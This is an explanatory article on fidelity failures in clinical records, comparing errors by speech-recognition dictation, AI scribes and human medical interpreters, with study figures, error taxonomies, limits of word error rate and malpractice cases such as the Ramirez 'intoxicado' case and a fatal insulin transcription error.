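# Fidelity failures in machine transcription and translation of clinical encounters

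## What a faithful record of a consultation is

People who act on a medical consultation afterwards mostly work from a rendering of the conversation: an interpreter's version in another language, a transcript, or the clinical note in the patient's record. Clinicians have long written those notes by hand or typed them. Many now dictate to speech recognition software, and a growing number use an AI scribe (usually called ambient voice technology in Britain), which records the whole consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note. Fidelity is how closely a rendering matches what people said. A faithful rendering does not lose, change or add anything of consequence.

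Dictated notes show three ways a record can be unfaithful. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 notes from two American hospital groups with the original recordings. One physician dictated four allergies and the software kept only the last, yellow dye. This is an omission, where something that was said is missing from the rendering. In another note, Rapamune, which prevents rejection of a transplanted organ, became Verapamil, a heart drug, at the same dose. This is a substitution. In a third, a "no" was added to the sentence "There is distal biliary obstruction" (a blocked bile duct). Anything in a rendering that nobody said is an addition, whether a person or a machine produced it. An addition generated by a model, often as fluent and plausible text, is usually called a hallucination.

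Many errors are harmless, such as when the same software wrote "cereal" for "serial" in the name of a procedure. An error is clinically significant if it could change diagnosis, treatment or the patient's understanding if left uncorrected. For example, when "The patient disagreed with this recommendation" was transcribed as "The patient did agree with this recommendation", the next clinician would have believed that the patient had accepted the advice. Zhou and colleagues used a somewhat wider definition, which also included errors that could lead to wrong bills or affect a lawsuit.

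Drug names, doses, allergies, negations, the side of the body and consent are critical items in a record, because one wrong word in them can do harm. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eight transcription systems on 100 surgical case reports read aloud. One system turned 50 micrograms of fentanyl, a strong opioid, into 15 mg, 300 times as much. Another turned hypothyroidism into hyperthyroidism, the opposite disease. The reviewers found 53 errors that could plausibly lead to severe harm or death, and 21 of them concerned a drug or its dose.

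### One consultation, step by step

An error can enter at any point between the patient's speech and the record, and a later step may carry it forward, correct it or make it worse. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) show this in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. Three medical students acted out consultations as a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter who made 20 scripted errors. The researchers then played the recordings to two commercial AI scribes.

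In one scene the patient says, in Spanish, that they do not hear well and sometimes have a ringing in the right ear. The interpreter passes on only the ringing, so the clinician has no reason to ask about hearing loss. A scribe that handles Spanish could in principle recover the missing symptom from the recording, but neither scribe did. One mentioned only the ringing in its note. The other wrote that the patient had ringing "with no other hearing problems", which put into the record a denial of a symptom the patient had reported.

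Of the 20 scripted errors, 11 reached one scribe's notes and 12 the other's. These are small numbers from acted scenes, and they depend on how the researchers classified unsupported denials, such as the one about hearing. They counted these denials as interpreter errors carried forward; counting them as the scribe's own hallucinations lowers the totals to 9 and 11. Sometimes a scribe recovered what the interpreter had dropped. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one note included it anyway. That note was faithful to the speaker, but it contained a symptom the clinician had never heard about during the visit.

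*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes how these tools usually work. The software records the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, and a large language model drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician then reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text enters the record.

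Speech recognition makes mistakes when there is noise, when several people are talking, and when speakers use technical words. It also often drops or garbles "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's only yes or no to a question. A transcript may also have every word right but attribute some to the wrong person, so that a doctor's question reads as a patient's complaint. For this reason, *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (2026) has a separate category for such errors.

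The drafting step introduces a different kind of mistake, because the model selects what to keep. It can omit a key negative finding or the advice on when to come back, put a correct detail under the wrong heading, or add a discussion of consent that never took place.

Sign-off is the clinician's approval of the draft, the last check before the text becomes the record. A reviewer can spot a wrong word more easily than a missing one, since catching an omission means remembering what ought to be there. Reviewers also check fluent text less closely. In the surgical readings, one transcript had 75 mg of aspirin where the speaker had said 300 mg. Doctors prescribe both doses, for different purposes, so the wrong one doesn't look odd. Even a perfect note is wrong if someone pastes it into another patient's record.

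Referral letters and patient summaries then draw on the record, and the next clinician reads it. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (2026) examined notes that a language model had rewritten for patients. The model changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". To a psychiatrist, suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour, so the new sentence rules out less than the original.

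### Why "faithful" means several things

Interpreters render speech or signing from one language into another, and translators do the same with written documents, according to UC Davis Health's guide for clinicians. Anyone who reads both languages can later compare a translation with its source, but an interpretation can be checked this way only if someone recorded the original speech or signing.

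The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American professional body, set the working rule for interpreters in 2005. Its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* require them to render every message "without adding, omitting, or substituting", even when a remark seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. This does not require word-for-word translation. The council is revising its code of ethics, and the draft's *Core Values* defines fidelity to the message as preserving the speaker's intended meaning, tone, style and goals, including humour and irony. An interpreter who translates an idiom literally fails to convey the message. The council's *Introduction to the Revised Code* says the draft also moves away from fixed rules and towards judging what serves the encounter best. This is probably a better description of good interpreting, but harder to score.

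A faithful transcript records the words people spoke, in the order they spoke them. Leaving out half a sentence is an error even if that half didn't matter.

A note has to leave things out, because a 2,000-word conversation is too long for the chart. O'Kane and colleagues point out in their review that it takes judgement to choose what is relevant, organise it and decide what can safely be omitted. A note is therefore faithful when everything it attributes to the conversation was said there and nothing that matters for care is missing. What matters for care is a clinical opinion, on which two competent doctors may differ. Additions are also hard to check, because a clinician may write down a finding from the physical examination without having said it aloud, and a reviewer who has only the recording would find no source for it.

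### Word error rate

For transcripts there is a standard measure, word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a correct version, called the reference, and finds the smallest number of single-word changes that turns one into the other. Then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. Because insertions count and N does not grow with them, the rate can exceed 100%.

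Suppose a clinician dictates "patient denies chest pain and takes metformin 500 mg twice daily", which is 11 words. If the software drops "and", the WER is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the meaning is unchanged. If it writes "has" instead of "denies", the WER is the same, but the record now describes a patient with chest pain. Even a correct transcript can have this WER under some scoring rules. The scoring tool described in *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) treats "five hundred" and "500" as the same but "milligrams" and "mg" as different words, so a transcript with "500 milligrams" would also score 9.1%.

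Length also hides errors. An invented ten-word sentence adds only half a percentage point to the word error rate of a 2,000-word consultation. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of about that size. The researchers mixed background noise into recordings of simulated consultations, and the transcript of one, about an aching ankle, gained an invented question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin".

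Researchers ran 272 simulated consultations through the same speech model and the same note-drafting model, with and without noise, and had a third model grade each note against a physician-checked reference. With the mildest level of steady background noise, the word error rate rose by only 0.71 points, but the share of notes graded unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. The exact percentages call for some caution because the grader was a model, but the comparison is still informative because the same model graded both sets of notes.

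Ranking products by WER has a similar problem. In the surgical readings, Heidi, a commercial AI scribe, had a median WER of 5.4%, against 11.7% for Whisper, OpenAI's speech model. Yet 54% of Heidi's transcripts contained at least one clinically significant error, compared with 44% of Whisper's. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so this does not show that Whisper is safer, but Heidi's lower WER did not visibly reduce the share of transcripts with such errors.

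Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, had two clinicians read 298 patient utterances that software had mistranscribed and judge whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate (WER) and a range of other metrics, including some built to compare meaning, only weakly distinguished harmless errors from serious ones. The clinicians gave the same rating in 79% of cases, and most of their disagreements were over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one.

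One remedy is to score only the medical words. Behling does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, which make up 2.7% of the words in one set of mock consultations. A multi-word name counts as a single unit, so "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" gets no partial credit for "insulin". This scoring reveals errors that the overall rate hides. On recordings dense with drug names, Whisper's error rate was 23.0% over all words and 30.8% over medical ones. But such a list has no obvious place for "denies" or "not", so it would most likely miss the reversed chest pain in the metformin sentence, which is why critical items need a separate check.

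WER is undefined where nobody spoke, because the correct transcript of silence, room noise or music is empty and N is zero. Any text the model produces is a hallucination, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) replaces WER with a yes-or-no score for each of these clips and reports the share for which the model produced any text. Behling's tool skips clips without speech. This avoids dividing by zero, but a system could fill every pause with invented sentences and still do well on a benchmark made up of separate clips.

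### Counting, and what to count against

The same errors look better or worse depending on the unit used to count them. These figures from Zhou and colleagues are for the software's drafts of the 217 notes, before any person had edited them.

| Unit | All errors | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| Average per note | 37.6 | 2.2 |
| Notes with at least one | 96.3% | 63.6% |

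The same drafts can accurately be described as having 0.4 clinically significant errors per 100 words or as containing at least one such error in almost two out of three cases. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how long the notes were and how the errors clustered. The dictations ranged from 59 to 1,911 words. At a constant 0.4 errors per 100 words, the shortest would contain 0.2 clinically significant errors on average and the longest 7.6. In the surgical readings, each additional 100 words roughly tripled the odds of at least one clinically significant error for four of the eight systems and made no clear difference for the other four.

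Studies of interpreters usually count errors per encounter, even though an encounter may last five minutes or fifty, because a Spanish sentence and its English rendering don't match word for word and so have no WER. In notes drafted by AI scribes, an addition is something in the note that was not in the conversation, and an omission is the reverse. The review by O'Kane and colleagues cites rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, but the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second a share of the sentences in the transcripts, so the two can't be meaningfully added or subtracted. Error totals also depend on the review standard, which tells reviewers what counts as an error.

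All of these counts depend on a reference, which for a consultation is usually the recording. To make their reference, Zhou and colleagues had a pharmacy or medical student transcribe each dictation afresh, replaying the audio at different speeds and checking the patient's chart where a drug order was partly inaudible. An auditor who checks a note only against the software's transcript will miss every error the transcript already contains. Auditors also need the intermediate versions to find where an error arose. Rabotin and colleagues had the audio and the final notes but no transcripts from the scribes, so they could not tell whether a missing Spanish phrase was lost in speech recognition or in drafting. Checking an interpreted visit also requires a listener who knows both languages.

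Clinics often will not have the recording. Products differ in how long they keep audio, and O'Kane and colleagues note a preference for deleting it automatically to protect privacy. A clinic that does this without first setting aside a sample loses the evidence an audit would need.

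## Human medical interpreters: the studies that counted their errors

On 22 January 1980 Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old in South Florida, developed a severe headache and collapsed. His Cuban family thought a fast-food hamburger had made him ill. At the hospital they said he was "intoxicado", which in Cuban Spanish means sick from something eaten or drunk. The emergency doctor understood "intoxicated" and treated him for a deliberate drug overdose. Ramirez had a haemorrhage in his brain, and at least 36 hours passed before anyone diagnosed it. He survived but remained quadriplegic.

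The fullest account is Gail Price-Wise's book *An Intoxicating Error*, based on interviews with Ramirez, his family, his doctors and the lawyers. Both sides thought they understood each other, so nobody called a qualified interpreter, meaning someone with tested language skills and training in interpreting.

The misunderstood word was only part of the problem. Ramirez's girlfriend mentioned that the two of them had been arguing, which suggested to the doctor a motive for an overdose, and Price-Wise argues that he also associated young Cuban men with drugs. According to an article by Price-Wise, quoted in Zhang's *Intoxicado* (2017), the physical examination also suggested an overdose at first. A Bolivian doctor who spoke Spanish admitted Ramirez to intensive care and could have checked the story with the family, but didn't. *An intoxicating error* (2016), a Working Immigrants blog post that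 relies on Price-Wise's research, quotes Ramirez's mother, who later recalled telling a doctor in broken English that the hamburger had "intoxicated" her son and that there was no alcohol and no drugs. If she remembered correctly, the doctor heard her denial and didn't act on it.

Later retellings simplify the case. In *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States*, Flores (2006) writes that paramedics misunderstood the word. Michigan Public's *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life* (2014) attributes the error to an interpreter. Price-Wise's version deserves more weight because she spoke to the people involved. In her version, there was no interpreter.

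The malpractice case ended in a $71 million settlement, meant to pay for the round-the-clock care Ramirez would need for life. One claim in the lawsuit was that he could have walked out of the hospital if a neurosurgeon had seen him sooner. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on that claim.

Words that sound alike in two languages can also cause misunderstandings. *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps*, from KFF Health News, describes a Russian-speaking man in upstate New York who kept using a word that sounded like "angina". Emergency staff ran thousands of dollars' worth of heart tests, but he had a bad sore throat.

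### Thirteen visits on tape

Cases like these show what can go wrong, but to learn how often, researchers have to record ordinary visits and count the errors.

Much of the later work on interpreters' errors builds on *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores, Laws and colleagues, 2003). The researchers taped 13 visits to a hospital outpatient clinic for children in which someone interpreted between Spanish and English. Six visits used professional hospital interpreters. The others used ad hoc interpreters, untrained people who happened to be available, including nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling. The researchers found 396 errors, an average of 31 per visit, and sorted them into five types.

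| Type of error | What the interpreter does | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something that was said | 52% |
| False fluency | Uses a wrong word, or one that doesn't exist in the language | 16% |
| Substitution | Replaces what was said with something else | 13% |
| Editorialisation | Presents a personal opinion as part of the interpretation | 10% |
| Addition | Puts in something nobody said | 8% |

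Three of these types, omission, substitution and addition, also occur in dictated notes. False fluency and editorialisation are more specific to interpreting. KFF Health News gives an example of false fluency in which an interpreter calls an ear an "ear-o" instead of an "oreja". A clinician who knows no Spanish has no way to notice the error, because the interpreter sounds confident. Editorialisation is even harder to spot, because the interpreter's opinion is presented as the patient's or doctor's own words.

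The researchers judged that 63% of the errors, or about 19 per visit, had potential clinical consequences. These errors altered, or could have altered, the medical history, the tests or treatment, the parent's understanding of the illness or the plans for follow-up. Some interpreters left out the dose and duration of an antibiotic, or questions about drug allergies. One told a mother to put cream over her child's whole body when the doctor had prescribed it for a rash on the face. Another told the mother of a seven-year-old with an ear infection to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, in the child's ears.

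The researchers rated 77% of the ad hoc interpreters' errors as potentially consequential, compared with 53% of the hospital interpreters' errors. The 53% figure suggested that employing someone as an interpreter was not enough to prevent potentially consequential errors.

### Training and the 100-hour mark

In a larger follow-up study, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) taped 57 visits to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts over 30 months. Twenty visits had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc interpreter and ten had none. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% had potential clinical consequences.

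| Who interpreted | Share of errors with potential consequences |
|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 12% |
| Ad hoc interpreter | 22% |
| Nobody | 20% |

Interpreting errors can occur even without an interpreter, when people rely on the little they know of each other's language. Flores's 2006 article describes a 12-year-old boy, whom he calls Raul, who came to a Boston emergency department with dizziness and a headache and had to interpret for himself. His mother said he had been "mareado", dizzy. The doctor, who knew a little Spanish, asked whether she was saying he looked yellow, which is "amarillo". She corrected this to dizzy and pale, which Raul interpreted for the doctor as "like paralyzed".

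By this measure an untrained interpreter was about as risky as none. A relative or friend may also answer the doctor without asking the patient or parent. Fox News, in *Interpreters in ER may limit medical errors, study suggests*, describes a case from the study in which a family friend told the doctor that a child took no medicines and had no drug allergies, without asking the mother. The answer may well have been right, but the doctor would have had every reason to believe that the friend had checked.

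Among the professionals, hours of training made a large difference, but years of experience did not. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less. Of the errors made by the well-trained group, 2% had potential consequences, compared with 12% for the other group. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially consequential error in every four visits for the well-trained interpreters and four in every visit for the others.

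The paper's abstract gives 12% as the share of errors that were consequential, both for all professional interpreters and for those with under 100 hours of training. Fox News applies the figure to trained interpreters generally, and KFF Health News only to the less-trained professionals. Both figures in the abstract can be right if the well-trained interpreters made so few errors that they hardly affected the total. For the combined figure still to round to 12%, they could have made no more than about a tenth of all the professionals' errors. With medians of 12 and 33 errors, that would mean they interpreted roughly four of the 20 professional visits. The 2% reported for them would then be based on about 50 errors, only one of them consequential.

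The evidence for a threshold at exactly 100 hours is thin, although the overall pattern is plausible. Flores and colleagues did not assign interpreters to visits at random, so those with more training may also have been more careful or worked for better-run services. Flores told KFF Health News that experienced interpreters know the medical terms and the ethics, and have knowledge to draw on in key situations. But the study found that training mattered and years on the job did not, which suggests that this knowledge does not come with time alone.

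Both tables show what share of errors could have mattered, not how often interpreters made errors. Michigan Public, like many summaries, described the 12% and 22% as error rates. An interpreter who makes 100 errors, ten of them dangerous, has a lower share (10%) than one who makes ten errors, three of them dangerous (30%), but is the worse interpreter.

The supply of well-trained interpreters is limited. Michigan Public reported in 2014 that Oregon had required hospitals to use professional interpreters for 13 years. Helen Eby, a certified medical interpreter there, said that only about 100 of the state's 3,500 medical interpreters had the right qualifications. Many hospitals instead used telephone services, whose staff often had no medical certification.

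### In person, by video or through a relative

*Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) compared three interpreting arrangements in adult primary care. The study recorded 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in Northern California in 2005. Professional interpreters worked by video in 22 visits and in person in five. In the other five, the interpreter was the patient's adult child or, in one case, a nurse with no training in interpreting. The same professionals worked in person and by video, and all had completed a 40-hour course and passed an exam in both languages.

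Four bilingual coders, two of them doctors, reviewed the transcripts without knowing which kind of interpreter each visit had. They divided the speech into segments, from a phrase to several paragraphs long, and marked each as accurate or as containing one of six kinds of error. Five of these match the types in the 2003 study. The sixth, answering for the patient or the doctor, came from the recordings. In one visit the doctor asked how often the patient had chest pain, and the interpreter answered for her, saying she had had it for a week.

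| | In person | By video | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Segments with an error | 25% | 23% | 54% |
| Segments with an omission | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| Segments where the interpreter answered for someone | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Errors of moderate or high clinical significance | 3% | 7% | 8% |

Professional interpreters were about as accurate by video as in person, and ad hoc interpreters made errors in twice as many segments as professionals did. The 32 visits averaged 27 errors each, and the two doctors rated 7.1% of the errors as moderately or highly significant. One patient said his chest did not hurt but that he felt he could not breathe, and the interpreter reported chest pain. A doctor told another patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. That would raise the daily dose from 4 to 6 grams of paracetamol,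 an overdose that can damage the liver.

The evidence on serious errors is much weaker than the evidence on all errors. Nápoles and colleagues write that significant errors were less likely with in-person professionals than with ad hoc interpreters, but their results don't support this. The paper reports negative "odds ratios", which are impossible, so the figures are almost certainly logarithms. Converted back, the odds that a segment contained any error were about 0.29 times as high with an in-person professional as with an ad hoc interpreter, a clear advantage. For significant errors the ratio is about 0.94, with a plausible range from 0.35 to 2.5, which is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no difference. The unadjusted comparison of 3%, 7% and 8% wasn't statistically significant either.

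But ad hoc interpreters made many more errors per visit, so their patients probably encountered a larger number of serious ones. Based on the segment counts, ad hoc interpreters made about 64 errors per visit, compared with 26 for in-person professionals and 19 for video. If the shares in the table hold, about five errors in an ad hoc visit and about one in a professional visit were moderately or highly significant. There were only five ad hoc visits, so one unusually bad interpreter could have produced much of the gap.

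Neither patients nor clinicians were reliable judges of accuracy. Patients gave in-person professionals and ad hoc interpreters the same average rating, 3.4 out of 5, and rated video interpreters higher, at 4.3. Clinicians' ratings did not differ clearly among the three. The researchers suggest that busy clinicians may feel that any interpreter will do. A simpler explanation is that clinicians know only one of the two languages, so they cannot tell when an interpreter leaves something out.

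### Why the shares run from 63% to 7%

The three studies found similar numbers of errors per visit but judged their seriousness very differently.

| Study | Setting | Visits | Errors per visit | Share judged to matter | Such errors per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores, Laws and colleagues, 2003 | Children's outpatient clinic | 13 | 31 | 63% | 19 |
| Flores and colleagues, 2012 | Two children's emergency departments | 57 | 33 | 18% | 6 |
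| Nápoles and colleagues, 2015 | Adult primary care | 32 | 27 | 7.1% | 2 |

Much of the gap between 63% and 7.1% comes from how the researchers classified errors. The 2003 study sorted errors into those with a potential consequence and those without. Nápoles and colleagues used four grades, from insignificant to highly significant, and the 7.1% covers only the top two. Their average rating of 1.67 is possible only if the grades run from 1 to 4 and about half of all errors were mildly significant. Adding these to the 7.1% brings the share to roughly 60%, close to the 2003 figure, so the two teams may have found similar rates of potentially consequential errors.

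The 18% from 2012 is harder to explain, since Flores led both studies and both classified errors simply as having potential consequences or not. The mix of interpreters can't account for it, because even the hospital interpreters in 2003, the better group, had a share of 53%, more than twice the 22% of the ad hoc interpreters in 2012. Conversations in an emergency department differ from those in an outpatient clinic, and different reviewers may have read "potential" more or less strictly. The earlier study covered only 13 visits, so chance could also have contributed.

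The counts per visit are not fully comparable either. Nápoles and colleagues recorded only the worst error in each segment, so a long answer with three mistakes counted as one error. Unlike the 2003 study, they also treated an interpreter answering for the patient as a separate type of error. A hospital comparing its interpreters with a published figure therefore has to use the study's definitions and units. Comparisons within one study, where the same people scored every visit by the same rules, are safer.

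### What "potential" leaves open

In all three studies, the researchers judged the consequences of errors from what people said on the recordings and did not follow patients to see what happened next. A doctor who is wrongly told about chest pain may examine the patient and discover that there is none. A parent who hears the wrong dose may read the right one on the bottle. In Physician's Weekly, Flores gives tablespoons mistaken for teaspoons as an example of an error with potential consequences. A tablespoon holds three times as much, but whether the child comes to harm depends on the drug and on how long the mistake lasts.

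In some cases the harm is known. *Language Barrier*, published on the American patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a child who received 12.5 times the intended dose of iron after a language barrier, apparently without lasting injury. In a worse case from Flores's 2006 article, a Spanish-speaking mother told a young doctor that her two-year-old daughter had fallen off a tricycle and hit herself. The doctor misunderstood two of her words, took the girl's fracture for abuse and called social services, who had the mother sign over custody of both her children without an interpreter present.

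*What We Know About Safety and Limited English Proficiency*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a review of malpractice claims at an insurer covering four states. Thirty-five claims, or 2.5% of those reviewed, involved language barriers, and they cost the insurer about $2.3 million in damages and settlements and $2.8 million in legal fees between 2005 and 2009. Many of the patients died or suffered irreparable harm. Most of the claims arose because staff had not used an appropriate interpreter. Most people who are harmed never sue, so claims are a small and unrepresentative sample and cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm per visit.

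Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Parent Comfort With English and Adverse Events Among Hospitalized Children*, found that children whose parents were less comfortable speaking English had about twice the odds of being harmed by their care. Nobody recorded the parents' conversations with staff, so the study cannot separate the effects of bad interpreting from those of missing interpreters, longer stays or staff who explained less. There is strong evidence that interpreters make many errors and that patients who face a language barrier come to more harm, but nobody has measured how much of that harm interpreters' errors cause.

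Accurate interpretation can also fail to prevent a mistake. The AHRQ guide describes a 65-year-old woman who came for surgery on a finger of her left hand and spoke only Spanish. No interpreter was available, so staff asked the doctor, who spoke Spanish, to interpret while they prepared her. He confirmed the correct procedure with her, then performed the wrong one. He soon noticed and performed the right operation the same day. AHRQ faults the team for poor communication.

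### Repair by asking

Interpreters can correct some errors before they cause harm. In one visit that Nápoles and colleagues recorded, an interpreter told the patient in Spanish to take two teaspoons of Robitussin, a cough medicine, twice a day, then asked the clinician in English whether it was two or four times a day. The researchers coded questions like this as accurate interpretation because they improve communication. A reviewer who scored the Spanish sentence alone would probably have marked it as a wrong dose, so auditors need to read the next few lines of a transcript before calling something an error.

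An interpreter can ask only if they notice the problem and feel entitled to interrupt. AHRQ warns that hospitals don't always give interpreters the standing to speak up when they see a misunderstanding, and recommends training them alongside doctors, nurses and front-desk staff. A daughter who interprets for her father may think she already knows the answer. Ad hoc interpreters answered for someone in 16% of segments, which suggests that this happens often. AI scribes can fail to ask too. In the acted consultations of Rabotin and colleagues, they copied many of the interpreter's mistakes into the note without querying them.

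Clinicians can also check for errors with "teach-back", a method AHRQ recommends in which the patient repeats the instructions in their own words. In the Tylenol case, a patient who answered "every four hours" would have exposed the mistake, provided the interpreter relayed the answer correctly. AHRQ also considers a qualified interpreter necessary for consent, discharge, surgery, emergency care and medication reviews.

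## Dictation: errors from the first draft to the signed note

Dictation is easier to check than interpreting. One person, usually practised at dictating, speaks to the software, knows what they meant and can read the result. In a recorded consultation, several people talk to each other rather than to the software, and the patient rarely sees the transcript.

Dictation should therefore be easy to transcribe, but it has its own errors, partly because some of the speaker's words are instructions to the software. *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015), a bulletin from the Joint Commission, an American hospital accreditor, describes a clinician who dictated "sulfa" as an allergy and then "next", apparently to move on. The software wrote "Xopenex", the name of an asthma drug, so the record listed a false allergy in place of the real one.

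Hospitals have organised dictation in two ways. In "back-end" dictation, software turns the clinician's recording into a draft, a medical transcriptionist corrects the draft, and the clinician reviews and signs it. In "front-end" dictation, the words go straight into the patient's record and the clinician is the only editor.

### Three versions of 217 notes

Zhou and colleagues studied back-end dictation by counting errors in the software's draft of each note, the version the transcriptionist returned and the version the physician signed. The notes came from 144 physicians, who dictated them in 2016 with software that both hospital groups have since replaced.

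| | Software draft | After the transcriptionist | After the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Share of errors that were clinically significant | 5.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors and 91% of the clinically significant ones. The physicians' review then removed only 29% of the remaining errors, but about half of the clinically significant ones (20 of 41). If physicians had reviewed the raw drafts instead and caught the same proportion, about 240 clinically significant errors would have remained, more than one per note. They might have caught more, since some errors in the drafts were obvious. One draft had "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said "follow up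 in 3 to 5 days".

Omissions were the most common error at every stage, making up 35% of errors in the drafts and 41% in the signed notes. Insertions came next (27% of errors in the drafts), followed by words the speaker had pronounced unclearly (18%). Most errors involved ordinary English words. Among clinical errors, those in drug names and doses fell from 186 in the drafts to 15 after transcriptionists revised the drafts and six after physicians signed the notes. Errors in physical examination findings fell from 45 to 15 after the transcriptionists' revisions and stayed there after signing. Physicians may have checked drug names and doses more carefully than the rest of the note.

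Clinicians also corrected some kinds of note more thoroughly than others. When signing office notes, they reduced the number of errors from 128 to 53, but in discharge summaries, which staff elsewhere often rely on, they reduced it only from 195 to 163.

Some errors survived every check. A physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, so an optional dose became a regular one. Transcriptionists marked words they could not make out with a row of question marks, for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. It seems unlikely that the physicians read these notes before signing them. Other physicians clearly read theirs, because they added information to 27% of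 the notes and deleted some from 17%.

The study may slightly undercount transcriptionists' errors, because the students who prepared the reference transcripts used the transcriptionist's version as a guide while they listened. A word that both the student and the transcriptionist misheard would not count as an error. Each of the two annotators also missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, although most of these were trivial. The researchers had no category for parts of the body and grouped negations with other common words, so their tables do not show how often a note named the wrong side of the body or left out a "no".

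The people involved probably mattered more than the software. The two hospital groups used the same product. One had more errors in its drafts than the other, 7.6 per 100 words compared with 6.6, but fewer in its signed notes, 0.2 compared with 0.6.

### The insulin dose in Alabama

Physicians in the study took a median of 23 hours, and as long as 146 days, to sign their notes, and other staff could read the unsigned notes in the meantime. In 2008, staff at an Alabama hospital relied on an unsigned summary, and a patient died.

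Thomas Hospital in Fairhope treated Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, for a clogged dialysis port and discharged her on 18 March, according to Birmingham Medical News' *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* (2013). Her doctor dictated a discharge summary with a dose of 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The typed version contained three critical errors, including a dose of 80 units.

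The hospital also had a form with the correct dose, but *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, by Rubin, Russell and Cohn, reports testimony that the records department was scanning the original forms when a nurse needed Juno's medication list for a rehabilitation facility. The nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an order form the doctor had already signed. Staff at the facility took it for a valid order and gave her 80 units. Her heart and breathing stopped, and she died on 27 March without regaining consciousness. Rubin and colleagues point out that neither the nurse nor anyone at the facility questioned the dose, although a quick look at a drug reference might have prompted a call to the doctor.

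The hospital's transcription company had passed the work to subcontractors in India. According to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, the typed text was supposed to be checked for quality in Mumbai and then sent to Atlanta before it reached the hospital, but the family's lawyer said nobody followed this procedure. Trial testimony showed that outsourcing had saved the hospital about two cents a line.

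In December 2012 a jury awarded the family $140 million, twice what their lawyer had suggested. AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) reported that the hospital called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal. The hospital, the transcription company and one of the subcontractors later settled confidentially, so the amount they paid is not public.

The Joint Commission presents the case as an example of the dangers of speech recognition. *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?*, a 2024 bulletin from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, also attributes the wrong dose to a note transcribed with such software. The accounts based on the trial say that people typed the dictation, and they don't mention speech recognition. Rubin and colleagues write that the subcontractors' workers transcribed it, and Business Alabama refers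 to a transcriptionist who misheard it.

The case does show that a transcriptionist can fail as a safeguard. The Joint Commission prefers editing by a third party to editing by the clinician alone, but in the Alabama case, its own example, the third party introduced the error. The figures from Zhou and colleagues still support that preference for ordinary notes. A transcriptionist's version is also a draft, however, and in Alabama staff used it before the doctor had a chance to review it.

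### Dictating without a transcriptionist

Many hospitals no longer have this safeguard. Zhou (2019), in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, reports that both hospital groups in the 2018 study had come to use mainly front-end dictation. The rate of 0.3 errors per 100 words in their signed notes therefore comes from a workflow they have largely given up.

Older evidence from radiology suggested that this change would increase errors. Du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015) write in *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* that radiologists have used speech recognition since 1981, but that the limited data showed more errors than when transcriptionists typed the reports. In one comparison of breast imaging reports, cited by Zhou and colleagues, 23% of those made with speech recognition contained a major error, compared with 4% of those dictated conventionally.

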